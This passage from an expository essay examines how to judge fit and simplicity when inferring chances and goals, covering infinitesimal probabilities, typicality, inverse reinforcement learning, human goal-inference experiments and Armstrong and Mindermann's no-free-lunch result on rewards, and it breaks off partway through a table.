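Herzberg (2007), in *Internal laws of probability, generalized likelihoods and Lewis' infinitesimal chances*, offers such a construction. The hyperreals contain infinite whole numbers as well as infinitesimals. Let η be an infinite whole number, and model the infinite run as η tosses. We can then calculate the probability of a sequence as if it were finite. If it has k heads and each toss has a chance p of heads, the probability is p^k × (1 − p)^(η−k). The calculation is justified by the *transfer principle*, which states that if a statement of a suitable logical form is true of ordinary numbers and functions, the corresponding statement is true of their hyperreal counterparts. Mathematicians call the sets and functions to which the principle applies *internal*. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, explains the last step, in which Herzberg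 gives each ordinary infinite sequence the probability of its hyperreal counterpart.

When a tenth of the tosses land heads, the 1/10 theory gives the sequence a chance of about 2^(−0.469η) and the even-chance theory gives it 2^(−η). Both chances are infinitesimal, but the first is larger by an infinite factor, about 2^(0.531η), so the 1/10 theory fits better, as Lewis would want. The choice of η changes the exact values but not their order. Herzberg extends the method to processes in which the chance of the next outcome depends on the present state.

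Wenmackers traces the disagreement to how the two treat the many functions that approximate the same ordinary chances. Elga treats them all equally, while mathematicians who work with hyperreals normally build one function for the case they are studying. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, defend that practice against a similar objection by Alexander Pruss, who proved that any hyperreal probability function has uncountably many rivals that lead to the same decisions. They show that these rivals are not internal, and call them parasitic because nobody can formulate them without first using the original function. Howson is not convinced that modellers should avoid functions that aren't internal, since some have been very useful in statistics and physics.

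A ban on them wouldn't be enough anyway. If we take Herzberg's function for the even-chance theory and move an infinitesimal share of probability onto the actual sequence, the result is still internal. To exclude it, we have to require the tosses to be *exactly* independent, with exactly the same chance of heads. Elga's theorem requires this only up to an infinitesimal. The exact requirement is short and natural, and it answers the worry in Elga's footnote for theories of this kind, because the good theory now has a simple statement and the doctored one doesn't. But it doesn't help with theories that assign no probability to the whole history, such as the equations Schwarz mentions that give only the chances of moving from one state to another.

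Infinitesimal chances also face a problem that doesn't depend on which function we choose. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that a fair coin tossed forever must have exactly zero chance of always landing heads. Suppose another fair coin starts at the first coin's second toss. Its chance of always landing heads should be the same as the first coin's, since the starting time doesn't matter. It should also equal the first coin's chance of landing heads on every toss after its first, since the two runs proceed side by side. But the first coin's chance of always landing heads is half its chance of landing heads from the second toss on, so both chances must be zero. Howson replies that the two events for the first coin differ in kind, because only one complete sequence makes it true that every toss lands heads, while two make it true that every toss after the first does (all heads, and one tail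 followed by all heads). Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*, reject the assumption that the ordinary counting numbers are the only way to model tossing "for the rest of time". In a model with a last toss, a coin that starts later makes fewer tosses.

So a defender of infinitesimal fit has to accept that the chance of all heads depends on how we model the run. Hofweber (2014) accepts something similar in *Infinitesimal Chances*, arguing that infinitesimals make sense of chance only when combined with the non-locality of chance and flexibility in how we measure it.

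### Densities

When exact outcomes have probability zero, statisticians usually compare theories by their *density*, a curve over the possible outcomes. The area under the curve over any range gives the probability of that range. Every theory gives zero probability to an atom decaying after exactly 1,600 years, but some give that time a higher density than others. Perhaps a theory's fit should be the density it gives to the actual history.

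Elga rejects this in an appendix. Densities are defined relative to a background measure of the size of sets of histories, and the theories must share that measure for their densities to be comparable. For infinite coin tosses, no single measure works for all the theories. Suppose there is a theory for every chance of heads x between 0 and 1, and let L(x) be the set of sequences in which the share of heads settles down to x. By the law of large numbers, the theory with chance x gives L(x) probability 1. If that probability comes from adding up densities, L(x) must have a positive size on the background measure. But the sets L(x) don't overlap, and there are uncountably many of them, one for each x. A probability measure can give positive size to only countably many such sets, because at most two can have size 1/2 or more, at most three can have size 1/3 or more, and so on.

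This proof needs a continuum of competing theories. A language with finite sentences can state only countably many, and any countable list of theories has a common measure, such as a weighted average of their probability functions. With that measure, we can give the 1/10 theory a positive density on L(1/10) and every other constant-chance theory a density of zero there, which is the right ranking. However, we could also change any theory's density at one history without affecting any probability, because a single history has measure zero. Fit would then depend on an arbitrary choice, as it did with infinitesimals. For densities on ordinary quantities such as time, we can avoid this by requiring them to be continuous, and Herzberg discusses such well-defined continuous versions. He claims only that densities avoid the zero-fit problem in many practically important cases. That seems right for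 a finite number of decays, where elapsed time is the common measure.

### Typicality and fit profiles

Elga's own remedy is to test a theory by the probabilities it gives to many weaker propositions, all true of the history and simple to express, rather than to Lewis's single proposition specifying the whole history. He takes the idea from the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, who in 1982 defined a world as *typical* with respect to a probability function if the function gives a nonzero probability to every test proposition that is true in that world.

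For coin tosses, the language is that of arithmetic with one added predicate, H(i), for "toss i lands heads". The test propositions have the form "there is an x such that for every y, ...", where the rest can be checked in finitely many steps. One example is "there is a point after which the share of heads so far always stays below one fifth". This is true of the sequence with a tenth heads, and it has probability 1 on the 1/10 theory but probability 0 on the even-chance theory, so the sequence is not typical for the even-chance theory. A sequence that is typical for that theory has heads half the time in the long run, contains the pattern HTH as often as THT, and still has these properties after we delete every other toss.

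Typicality is all-or-nothing, but comparing theories by fit requires degrees. Elga therefore compares *fit profiles*, the lists of chances that theories give to the true test propositions. One theory fits better than another if its chances are predominantly greater. He doesn't define "predominantly", and accepts that some pairs of theories may be incomparable. Lewis already hoped that one system would come out best on any reasonable way of balancing the virtues, and Elga thinks it is only a small drawback to extend that hope to reasonable ways of comparing profiles.

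The restriction to simple propositions is essential. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild observe in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) that we can't define a typical world as one that belongs to no set of probability zero, because in the usual continuous setting every world belongs to such a set, for example the set containing only that world. But what counts as simple depends on the language. If we add a predicate A(i), true of exactly the numbers of the tosses that in fact land heads, then "toss i lands heads just when A(i)" is a short truth that specifies the whole history. Every theory with a constant chance between 0 and 1 gives this truth probability zero, so the history is typical for none of them. Elga's remedy therefore needs a restriction on vocabulary, just as Lewis's standard of simplicity does.

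Barrett and colleagues replace simple expressibility with computability, using a definition that Per Martin-Löf gave in 1966. A test is a computable recipe for a series of sets of sequences, where the nth set has probability at most 2^−n. A sequence fails the test if it lies in all of the sets, and it is *Martin-Löf random* with respect to a probability function if it passes every such test. This excludes exactly the sequences that are special in some effectively describable way. It also reduces the dependence on vocabulary, since rewriting the outcomes in new terms makes no difference if a computer could translate in both directions. A word like "queese" would therefore be harmless. The predicate A would not help to construct a test unless a program could compute the actual outcomes.

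They use the definition to state a law, not to rank theories. Under this law, only random worlds are physically possible. Their example is Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles have definite positions and the starting positions determine every measurement result. The theory needs an assumption that the starting positions are typical, and they replace it with the requirement that these positions be Martin-Löf random. The usual quantum statistics then follow for every computable series of measurements, but they can't follow for every possible series, because a demon who knew all the positions could choose each measurement to get the same result every time.

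Neither version of typicality excludes gerrymandered theories. Suppose an infinite run of tosses is typical for the even-chance theory, and compare that theory with one that lists the first million outcomes exactly and gives an even chance to the rest. The run is typical for both, because they agree about everything after the first million tosses. The list does better on fit profiles, since it gives probability 1 to every true proposition about the early tosses and matches its rival on the later ones. Elga's remedy restores the ranking of the 1/10 theory above the even-chance theory, as he intended, but we still need simplicity to exclude the list.

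### Fit as accuracy

Hicks (2016), in *Making Fit Fit*, objects instead that Lewis's measure scores a theory on the world as a whole, so a theory might fit well but give little information about the local events that people need to predict. Hicks proposes to measure fit by accuracy, adding up the theory's inaccuracy on each proposition. When the theory gives a proposition the chance c, the inaccuracy is (1 − c)² if the proposition is true and c² if it is false. Taking one proposition for each of the 100 tosses, the 1/10 theory has a total inaccuracy of 10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01 = 9, and the even-chance theory has 100 × 0.25 = 25. For infinite worlds, Hicks suggests either using Elga's test propositions or taking the limit of the sum as events are added one by one. The sum grows without bound on both theories, so taking the limit only works if we divide by the number of tosses, which gives 0.09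 and 0.25.

A complete list of outcomes is perfectly accurate, so something has to count against it. Hicks doubts that a preference for brevity is enough. It isn't obvious in what sense 0.4999999 is more complex than 0.5, and quantum theory often gives chances that are irrational numbers, whose decimals never end. (An irrational number can still have a short definition, so this is a problem for counting digits more than for description length.) On one of Hicks's two proposals, a theory is simpler if it distinguishes fewer types of situation. Each type then has more instances, so its chance is easier to discover by observation. At a minimum, if no evidence could distinguish two situations, the theory must give their outcomes the same chances.

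The requirement excludes bare lists of exceptions directly, without weighing bits against bits. If nothing about junctions 7 and 13 set them apart, no theory may treat the mouse's turns there differently from the others. The squared measure needs this requirement because, on accuracy alone, a refuted list can still beat an error rate. Suppose the mouse errs at two of its next twenty junctions. The hypothesis that it errs only at 7 and 13 gave those mistakes probability zero, so its misfit in bits is infinite. But its squared inaccuracy over all forty junctions is only 2, against 3.6 for a 10% error rate.

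The requirement is less decisive against a switch of goals after junction 20. In physics, Hicks treats two experiments with the same set-up as equivalent even in different laboratories, and prefers theories that ignore location in space and time. A mouse at its twenty-first junction may be fuller or more tired than at its first, so a change of goals there could correspond to a real difference. The requirement excludes a change of goals only if it corresponds to no difference in the mouse or the maze.

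### From histories to choices

Elga writes only about laws of nature, so applying his objection to goals is a further step. The objection doesn't affect an observer with a finite record of choices between definite options, because a hypothesis that gives each recorded choice a positive probability also gives the whole record a positive probability, however small. A hypothesis can still score zero by ruling out something the agent did. For example, the hypothesis that the agent is perfectly rational scores zero after one mistake. Unlike the zeros in Elga's objection, this zero refutes the hypothesis.

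Choices among a continuous range of options need densities. Suppose the mouse can run in any direction in an open arena, and one hypothesis is that it picks a direction at random. As Bottazzi and Katz note about spinning pointers, it doesn't matter whether we measure angles in radians or degrees, because the probability of any arc is the same in both. But the density is 1/(2π), about 0.16, per radian and 1/360, about 0.003, per degree. Treating the density as a probability gives a misfit of 2.7 bits per choice in radians and 8.5 in degrees. Changing the units shifts the misfit of every density hypothesis by the same amount, so it can't change their ranking. It can change the ranking when one hypothesis gives a density and another gives some exact direction a positive probability.

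With densities, a hypothesis that lists the mouse's directions can also make up for its extra length by fitting better. It can put all its density in a narrow spike around the direction the mouse took. Halving the width of the spike doubles the density and reduces the misfit by one bit, but stating the position to twice the precision takes one more bit. In degrees, the total stays at log₂ 360, or 8.5 bits, which is the score of the random hypothesis. This is the same near-tie as between an error rate and a list of errors. Recording directions to the nearest degree turns densities back into probabilities and removes the dependence on units, as long as everyone rounds in the same way, but it doesn't break the tie. Rounding is also realistic. Wenmackers reports that Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms, later regarded perfectly precise outcomes as an artificial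 addition to the events we actually observe.

Elga's problem returns in full if the data are what the agent *would* do in infinitely many circumstances, as they are for Lewis's interpreter. Suppose each circumstance has one definite response. A hypothesis on which the agent errs independently 10% of the time then gives the complete set of responses probability zero, and so does the hypothesis that it responds at random. There are two ways to avoid this. The first is to suppose that the agent's dispositions are chancy. The fact to explain is then a 90% chance of turning towards the cheese, which a hypothesis can match exactly. The second is to make fit all-or-nothing, as Lewis did in 1983, but then one error rules out a goal.

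A third option is to average the misfit over choices. For an infinite run of choices in order, calculate the misfit of the first n, divide by n, and see where the result settles as n grows. Suppose the mouse keeps making errors at a tenth of its junctions for ever:

| Hypothesis | Bits to state, beyond "wants cheese" | Average misfit per choice, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| It turns at random | 0 | 1 |
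| It wants cheese and errs 10% of the time | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| The same, with the first twenty turns listed exactly | about 15 | 0.47 |
| It wants cheese up to junction 20 and shuns it afterwards, with the same reliability | about 8.5 | 3.0 |

The average ranks the error-rate hypothesis above random turning without using infinitesimals. It also counts decisively against the switch, but an observer whose record stops at junction 20 can't use that result. The list of early turns doesn't improve fit, because a finite number of choices doesn't affect an average over infinitely many. Simplicity can therefore exclude the list.

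But averaging upsets the balance between simplicity and fit. If we also divide the length of the hypothesis by n, every finite length approaches zero as n grows, and even the most elaborate hypothesis wins if its average misfit is slightly lower. A theory that sets the chance at 0.4999999 would then beat one that sets it at 0.5 whenever the long-run share was 0.4999999, which is the kind of case where Lewis wanted the simpler theory to win. If we leave the length undivided, the error-rate hypothesis totals 3.2 + 0.47 bits, or about 3.7, and loses to random turning, which totals 1. No hypothesis that takes more than one extra bit to state could beat random turning between two options, because one bit is the most it can save. Anyone who averages has to choose a new way to weigh length against misfit, and neither Lewis nor Elga supplies one.

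The average also depends on the order in which the cases are listed, and the situations an agent might face have no order like the time order of tosses in a history. Suppose a mouse would turn towards cheese at every junction without a cat and away from it at every junction with one, and that there are infinitely many possible junctions of each kind. If we list the two kinds alternately, the hypothesis that the mouse seeks cheese with a 10% error rate has an average misfit of 1.7 bits, which is worse than the hypothesis that it turns at random. If we list nine junctions without cats for every one with a cat, the average is 0.47 bits, which is better than the random hypothesis, though the mouse's dispositions are the same. We could make the average definite by weighting each situation by how often the agent is likely to meet it, but then a goal that affects behaviour only in rare emergencies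 would hardly change the score.

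## Computing goals from behaviour, and how people do it, from 2000

Neither Lewis nor Elga offered a procedure for working out what a particular agent wants. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed one in 2000, called inverse reinforcement learning. It takes an agent's actions and a description of its surroundings, and searches for a reward function under which those actions are the best available. One motive was that people can demonstrate tasks, such as scrambling an egg, for which they can't write down a reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys later work.

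A machine could copy the demonstration instead of inferring a goal from it. Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward function on grounds of simplicity, since it often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. "It wants cheese" applies in every maze, so it can replace a separate list of turns for each one. In practice, reward functions aren't always short. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and its reward function has 360 million adjustable numbers. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

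Ng and Russell's early method searched for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Real demonstrators make mistakes and care about things the observer hasn't listed, so their behaviour may not be best under any candidate reward function. Since 2007, many methods have therefore modelled the demonstrator's choices as noisy.

### The noisy-choice model

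Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on in its usual way. The noisy-choice model gives that action the probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. Each extra unit of expected reward multiplies the odds of an action by the same factor, so better actions are exponentially more likely.

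If a mouse gets a reward of 1 for turning towards cheese and 0 for turning away, β = 2.2 gives odds of nine to one that it turns towards the cheese, which matches the 90% reliability in the earlier example. If the cheese were worth half as much, the odds would fall to three to one. Unlike a fixed error rate, the model therefore predicts that mistakes are more common when they lose less reward.

The economists Daniel McFadden, in 1973, and John Rust, in 1987, derived the same formula differently. In their models the agent always takes the action it likes best, but the observer can't see everything that affects its preferences. If the hidden influences follow a particular probability distribution, the agent's choices look exactly like noisy ones. Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula again by looking for the policy that matches certain averages in the demonstrations, such as the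 distance travelled, and is otherwise as random as possible. Their model predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in trips held back for testing.

So we can't tell from the formula whether a wrong turn was a mistake. The mouse at junction 7 may have made one, or it may have smelled a cat that the observer missed.

### Fit and simplicity in Bayes' rule

An observer can combine this model with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the rule as

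P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, the *likelihood*, is the probability that an agent with this goal would act as the agent did. That is fit, and the noisy-choice model supplies it. The second factor, the *prior*, is the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

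−log₂ P(actions | goal, environment) − log₂ P(goal | environment)

The first term measures, in bits, how poorly the goal fits the behaviour. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to state a goal, it favours simpler goals, and the second term is the goal's description length plus a constant. The most probable goal is then the one with the lowest sum of misfit and description length.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prior. A record that stops at junction 20 is equally likely under cheese and queese, so it doesn't change the odds between them. If the prior depends on length, the difference of about five bits makes those odds about 40 to 1 in favour of whichever goal is shorter in the observer's language. A prior can also reflect more than length. For example, a low prior for wanting a saucer of mud would bring in something like Lewis's principle of charity.

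### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

A constant reward function makes any behaviour optimal, because every action earns the same reward. So a perfectly rational mouse that is indifferent to everything might turn towards the cheese twenty times in a row. The noisy-choice model makes this unlikely, because under that model an indifferent mouse turns at random.

Rescaling is harmless for a different reason. If every reward is multiplied by ten, so that cheese is worth 10 instead of 1, the best action stays the same. A noisy mouse would choose it more often, but an observer who divides β by ten gets the old probabilities back.

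Adding a *potential* to the rewards is a more serious matter. A potential is a bonus for entering a situation that the agent repays on leaving it. Imagine a junction where the right-hand passage leads to cheese worth 10, and the left-hand passage leads through a straw-lined chamber to an empty dead end. Now add 20 to the reward for turning left and subtract 20 for walking out of the chamber. Going left still totals 0 and going right still totals 10, so the mouse goes right as before. In general, for any function h of situations, an observer can replace r(s, a) with

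r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next situation, E is the average over possible next situations, and γ is the factor, just below 1, by which the agent discounts each later step. An agent that stays where it is loses a little reward at every step, and over time these losses add up to the whole bonus. Since the change shifts Q by the same amount for every action in a given situation, a noisy agent's choices don't change either.

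One choice of h makes the reward for each action the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. A mouse that turns towards the cheese 90% of the time would get about −0.1 for each turn towards it and −2.3 for each turn away. This goal is especially empty, because it amounts to wanting to do whatever one does. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward function fits any observed policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it myopic, because an agent with these rewards never needs to look ahead. Simplicity can often exclude it, because specifying it in a large maze takes a number for every move, whereas specifying a taste for cheese takes only the cheese's location.

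Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a noisy agent in one fixed environment, where the observer knows the agent's reliability and how the environment works. They prove that two reward functions then produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a potential, apart from changes in situations that have probability zero. Earlier versions of the theorem covered only finite sets of situations and actions, and theirs also covers continuous ones. Behaviour can't fully determine the reward function because a policy contains fewer numbers. In a maze with n situations and two actions in each, a policy contains n separate probabilities, but a reward function contains 2n numbers.

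Mistakes help the observer here. If a perfectly rational mouse prefers cheese to bread and bread to straw, its choices reveal only that order. If a noisy mouse takes cheese over bread nine times in ten and bread over straw three times in four, its choices also reveal that the first difference in value is twice the second, because the first odds (9 to 1) are the square of the second (3 to 1).

More data from the same environment can't remove a potential. For reward functions built from a fixed list of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, but their measure of error ignores differences that don't affect behaviour. The theorem also exempts situations of probability zero, so if the maze ends at junction 20, it doesn't distinguish a mouse that would avoid cheese at a twenty-first junction from one that wouldn't.

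### Changing the maze, and learning from poor choosers

A second environment can separate goals that the first could not. Suppose an experimenter reroutes the left-hand passage so that it misses the straw chamber. A mouse with the altered reward function now goes left, because it still earns 20 for turning left and no longer loses the 20 afterwards, while a mouse that only wants cheese still goes right. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 theorem by Haoyang Cao and colleagues showing that behaviour in two environments that work sufficiently differently determines the rewards up to a constant.

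This difference mattered in a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, in which a simulated four-legged ant had to move after losing the use of two legs. An imitation method whose implied reward was tied to the original body's mechanics failed completely. With a method that separated the reward from the potential, the ant learned a new crawling gait.

But the theorem assumes that the agent has the same reward function in both environments. Without that assumption, any behaviour in the second maze can be explained by supposing that the mouse changed its goal when it entered, which is a version of the switch hypothesis.

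Economists often have data from only one environment, so they remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. In a 2026 study of serial fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets zero reward from then on. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but may predict the wrong response to a new policy.

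The noisy-choice theorems also require the observer to know the form and amount of the noise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use no model of noise. Their method uses several demonstrators, none of which has to choose well. For each demonstrator, someone states a limit on how far its results fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

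Suppose the values of cheese and bread add up to 1, and a mouse that takes cheese 80% of the time loses at most 0.1 per choice on average. If bread were better by some amount d, the mouse would lose 0.8d, so d can't exceed 0.125. If cheese were better by d, it would lose 0.2d, so d can't exceed 0.5. Suppose a second mouse chooses at random and loses at most 0.05 per choice on average. It would lose 0.5d whichever food were better, so d can't exceed 0.1 in either direction, a much narrower range even though the second mouse isn't an expert.

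Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of surviving reward functions. They also bound the remaining error in two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour. In the second, none of them needs to come close, but together they must be varied enough that every badly wrong reward function violates at least one demonstrator's limit. Two standard methods, one based on noisy choice and the other on ranking the demonstrators, can stay wrong by a fixed amount even when the first bound is arbitrarily small.

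This is a real advance on requiring an expert, but the limits themselves don't come from behaviour. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. And if cheese and bread are worth exactly the same, no demonstrator loses anything, so the constant reward function passes every test and an extra rule has to exclude it. (Armstrong and Mindermann's proof deals with agents whose rationality the observer doesn't know at all.)

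### How people judge the goal of a moving dot

People constantly infer goals, apparently with ease, so their judgements may show which priors work. Baker and colleagues tested this with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told people that the dot was an intelligent alien, then compared the participants' judgements with the output of programs that invert a planner. These programs calculate how a noisily rational agent would move towards each goal and apply Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

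The programs differed in their priors. One allowed only a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change along the way, and a third allowed a subgoal, a place the alien wanted to visit first. The comparison also included a simple rule based only on the dot's latest movement. The table shows how well each program and the simple rule correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

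| What the model allows | Goal judged partway along the path (16 people) | Earlier goal judged in hindsight (16 people) | Next path predicted (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, each of the 99 animations paused before the dot reached any of three marked goals, A, B and C, and participants rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. When the dot went around a solid wall, people thought A and B about equally likely. When it went around a wall with a gap, they thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

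The changing-goal model beat the simple rule by only 0.97 to 0.96, because all the models agree in most animations. The difference comes from a few paths whose latest steps suited A and B equally while the earlier steps favoured A. In one such case people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which the simple rule could not reproduce. The changing-goal model's advantage over a fixed-goal model is much clearer. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) tried many settings for noise and for the chance of a change in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier report on the first two experiments. In the first experiment, every version with changing goals reached at least 0.91, and no version with a fixed goal got above 0.83.

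The second experiment showed people the whole path and asked what goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. A model with one constant goal has to give the same answer for every point on a path. People's answers changed from point to point, so both the fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly.

The third experiment is the most relevant to gerrymandering. A long enough string of subgoals can fit any path exactly, and Baker and colleagues warn that an observer who adds them freely will overfit. The researchers showed participants up to four paths by the same alien from different starting points, then asked which of two routes it would take from a new one. People inferred a subgoal when the alien kept detouring through the same square for no visible reason, but not when a wall explained the detour or when the paths had no square in common.

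This is how a trade-off between simplicity and fit should work. The grid had 136 squares, so if all of them are equally probable in advance, naming one as a subgoal takes about seven bits. The subgoal adds those bits only once, while each unexplained detour worsens the fit of the simpler goal. The changing-goal model, which had performed best in the first two experiments, explained every detour as a change of goal and so predicted more arbitrary changes in future. It could fit the old paths but made only weak predictions about the next one.

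In each experiment, the kind of goal that best matched people's judgements also made the displayed paths most probable overall. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose both the kind of goal to consider and the particular goal by how well each explains what they have seen.

### Allowing for mistakes

The noisy-choice model treats every mistake as a slip in choosing the next action, but people recognise other kinds. Someone who walks to the bus stop and then turns back for their keys has planned badly, yet the model would treat each step towards the bus stop as a separate slip. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that can slip, plan only a few steps ahead, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

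In their first experiment, an agent tried to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, where each key worked only once. In one animation, it used a key too early and could no longer reach the red gem. As soon as it opened the first door, the 18 participants whose answers counted thought it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would fail. The noisy-choice model assumes the agent has already calculated the consequences of every move, so it lowered the probability of red and favoured a yellow gem that needed no keys. Across 16 animations, the new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements.

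In the second experiment, with 27 participants, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it built "paer", people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The noisy-choice model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The new model's overall correlation was 0.86. Models with only action errors did slightly better than the new model on simple slips in the maze, and the noisy-choice model did well on planning mistakes in the block task, perhaps because the agent could undo them in a move or two.

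In these results, how well a goal fits the behaviour depends heavily on how the agent is assumed to plan. "It wants the red gem" fits badly if the agent plans perfectly, but well if it is short-sighted. An observer could abuse this freedom by inventing a different excuse for every move, but unlike short-sightedness, those excuses would not help predict the agent's mistakes in the next maze.

### Agreement with people is not truth

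The experiments show that in simple settings people expect roughly efficient action, allow for mistakes, and accept a more complicated goal only when the evidence justifies it. They show much less about how people exclude goals like queese, because in most of the tasks the researchers named the possible goals in advance, and none of the options was gerrymandered. People did allow for changes of goal. In the model that best fit the first experiment, the alien had a one-in-four chance of changing its goal after each step. But that chance was the same at every step, and none of the experiments tested whether people consider a change timed to fall just after the record ends.

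The correlations measure agreement between a model and people, and both could be wrong. In a sense, both were wrong in Baker and colleagues' experiments, because the dot had no goal and simply followed a path the researchers had drawn. The researchers had also told participants to treat the dot as an agent, so the experiments could not test whether people can tell when there is no goal to find. They cite other studies suggesting that people see purposes in moving shapes even when an experimenter asks them not to.

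Human judgements about goals probably deserve some trust where people have had practice and feedback, such as when they watch others find their way around. But Baker and colleagues compare even these judgements to intuitive physics, where our mental models can be simpler than the world. An animal or a program may plan in ways that people have never had to predict.

Lewis holds that folk psychology defines belief and desire, but his interpreter also knows what the agent would do in other circumstances, so people's agreement about an agent's goal isn't enough to make them right. If someone had moved goal B, an alien that wanted to reach it would have changed course, while the dot in the recorded animation would have followed the same path.

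## The proof that simplicity does not single out the right goal, 2018

The noisy-choice model and the people in Baker's experiments both start from an assumption about how well the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without one. They give the observer the agent's complete policy π, which is far more data than anyone has in practice. The observer must split π into a planner p and a reward function R, choosing among all the compatible pairs, those with p(R) = π.

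Once the observer has the whole policy, two of the three standards no longer help. All compatible pairs predict the same action in every situation, so they all fit the behaviour perfectly and are equally informative about it. (The hypothesis that the mouse will shun cheese after junction 20 is no longer a rival, because it implies a different policy.) Only simplicity can still distinguish between the pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours the wrong ones.

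For example, a mouse in a set of large mazes might find its way to the cheese efficiently, except that it always turns left when a bell rings. Most people would say that it wants cheese and that the bell startles it.

### Any goal is compatible with any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. With such a planner, our mouse's behaviour is compatible with wanting cheese, wanting bells or wanting to starve.

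The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so. A perfectly rational planner can produce any policy, so the observer can never refute the hypothesis that the mouse is perfectly rational and likes turning left when bells ring. Unlike the ordinary ambiguity between reward functions, this ambiguity can remain no matter how many new environments the observer watches the mouse in.

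Now suppose a machine tries to serve the mouse and knows only the mouse's policy. The machine's *regret* is the reward it fails to obtain, compared with the best it could have done under the mouse's true reward function. For any policy π that the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the machine does, its regret on some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted rewards. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought that extending the result to preferences took little work, and advised them to emphasise their results on simplicity instead.

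The half comes from pairing a reward function with its negative. Suppose a mouse that loves cheese values a cage with cheese at 1 and an empty cage at −1, while a mouse that hates cheese has the opposite values. A machine that always supplies cheese has a regret of 0 with the first mouse and 2 with the second. If it never supplies cheese, these figures are reversed. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 with either mouse. In general, the regrets under a reward function and its negative add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

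The bound concerns the worst case. It doesn't follow that the machine will probably do badly, because the bound assigns no probabilities to the reward functions. But an observer who wants probabilities needs to know how likely the policy is under each reward function, and that depends on how likely each planner is:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), the left-hand side has no value.

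*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar result for passive records. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records, but the person's preferred action differs between them. Any method of guessing that action from the records is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, because its chances of success in the two worlds add up to at most 1. The paper names three remedies: reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. Only the last can help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already has the agent's complete policy, including what the agent would say if asked and how it would respond to experiments.

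### Four explanations that simplicity doesn't exclude

Results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, usually no longer apply once we prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of each pair by its description length, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because applying p to R gives the policy. So a pair built from the policy by adding only a few bits must be nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann build three such pairs. Two of them use a *greedy* planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to the action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action.

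| Planner | Reward function | The mouse, on this explanation | A machine that served this goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows the policy | Zero for everything | Wants nothing | Could do anything |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the mouse does | Wants to make exactly the turns it makes, including left turns at bells | Would keep it making those turns |
| Greedy in reverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the mouse does | Hates every turn it makes | Would stop it from making them |

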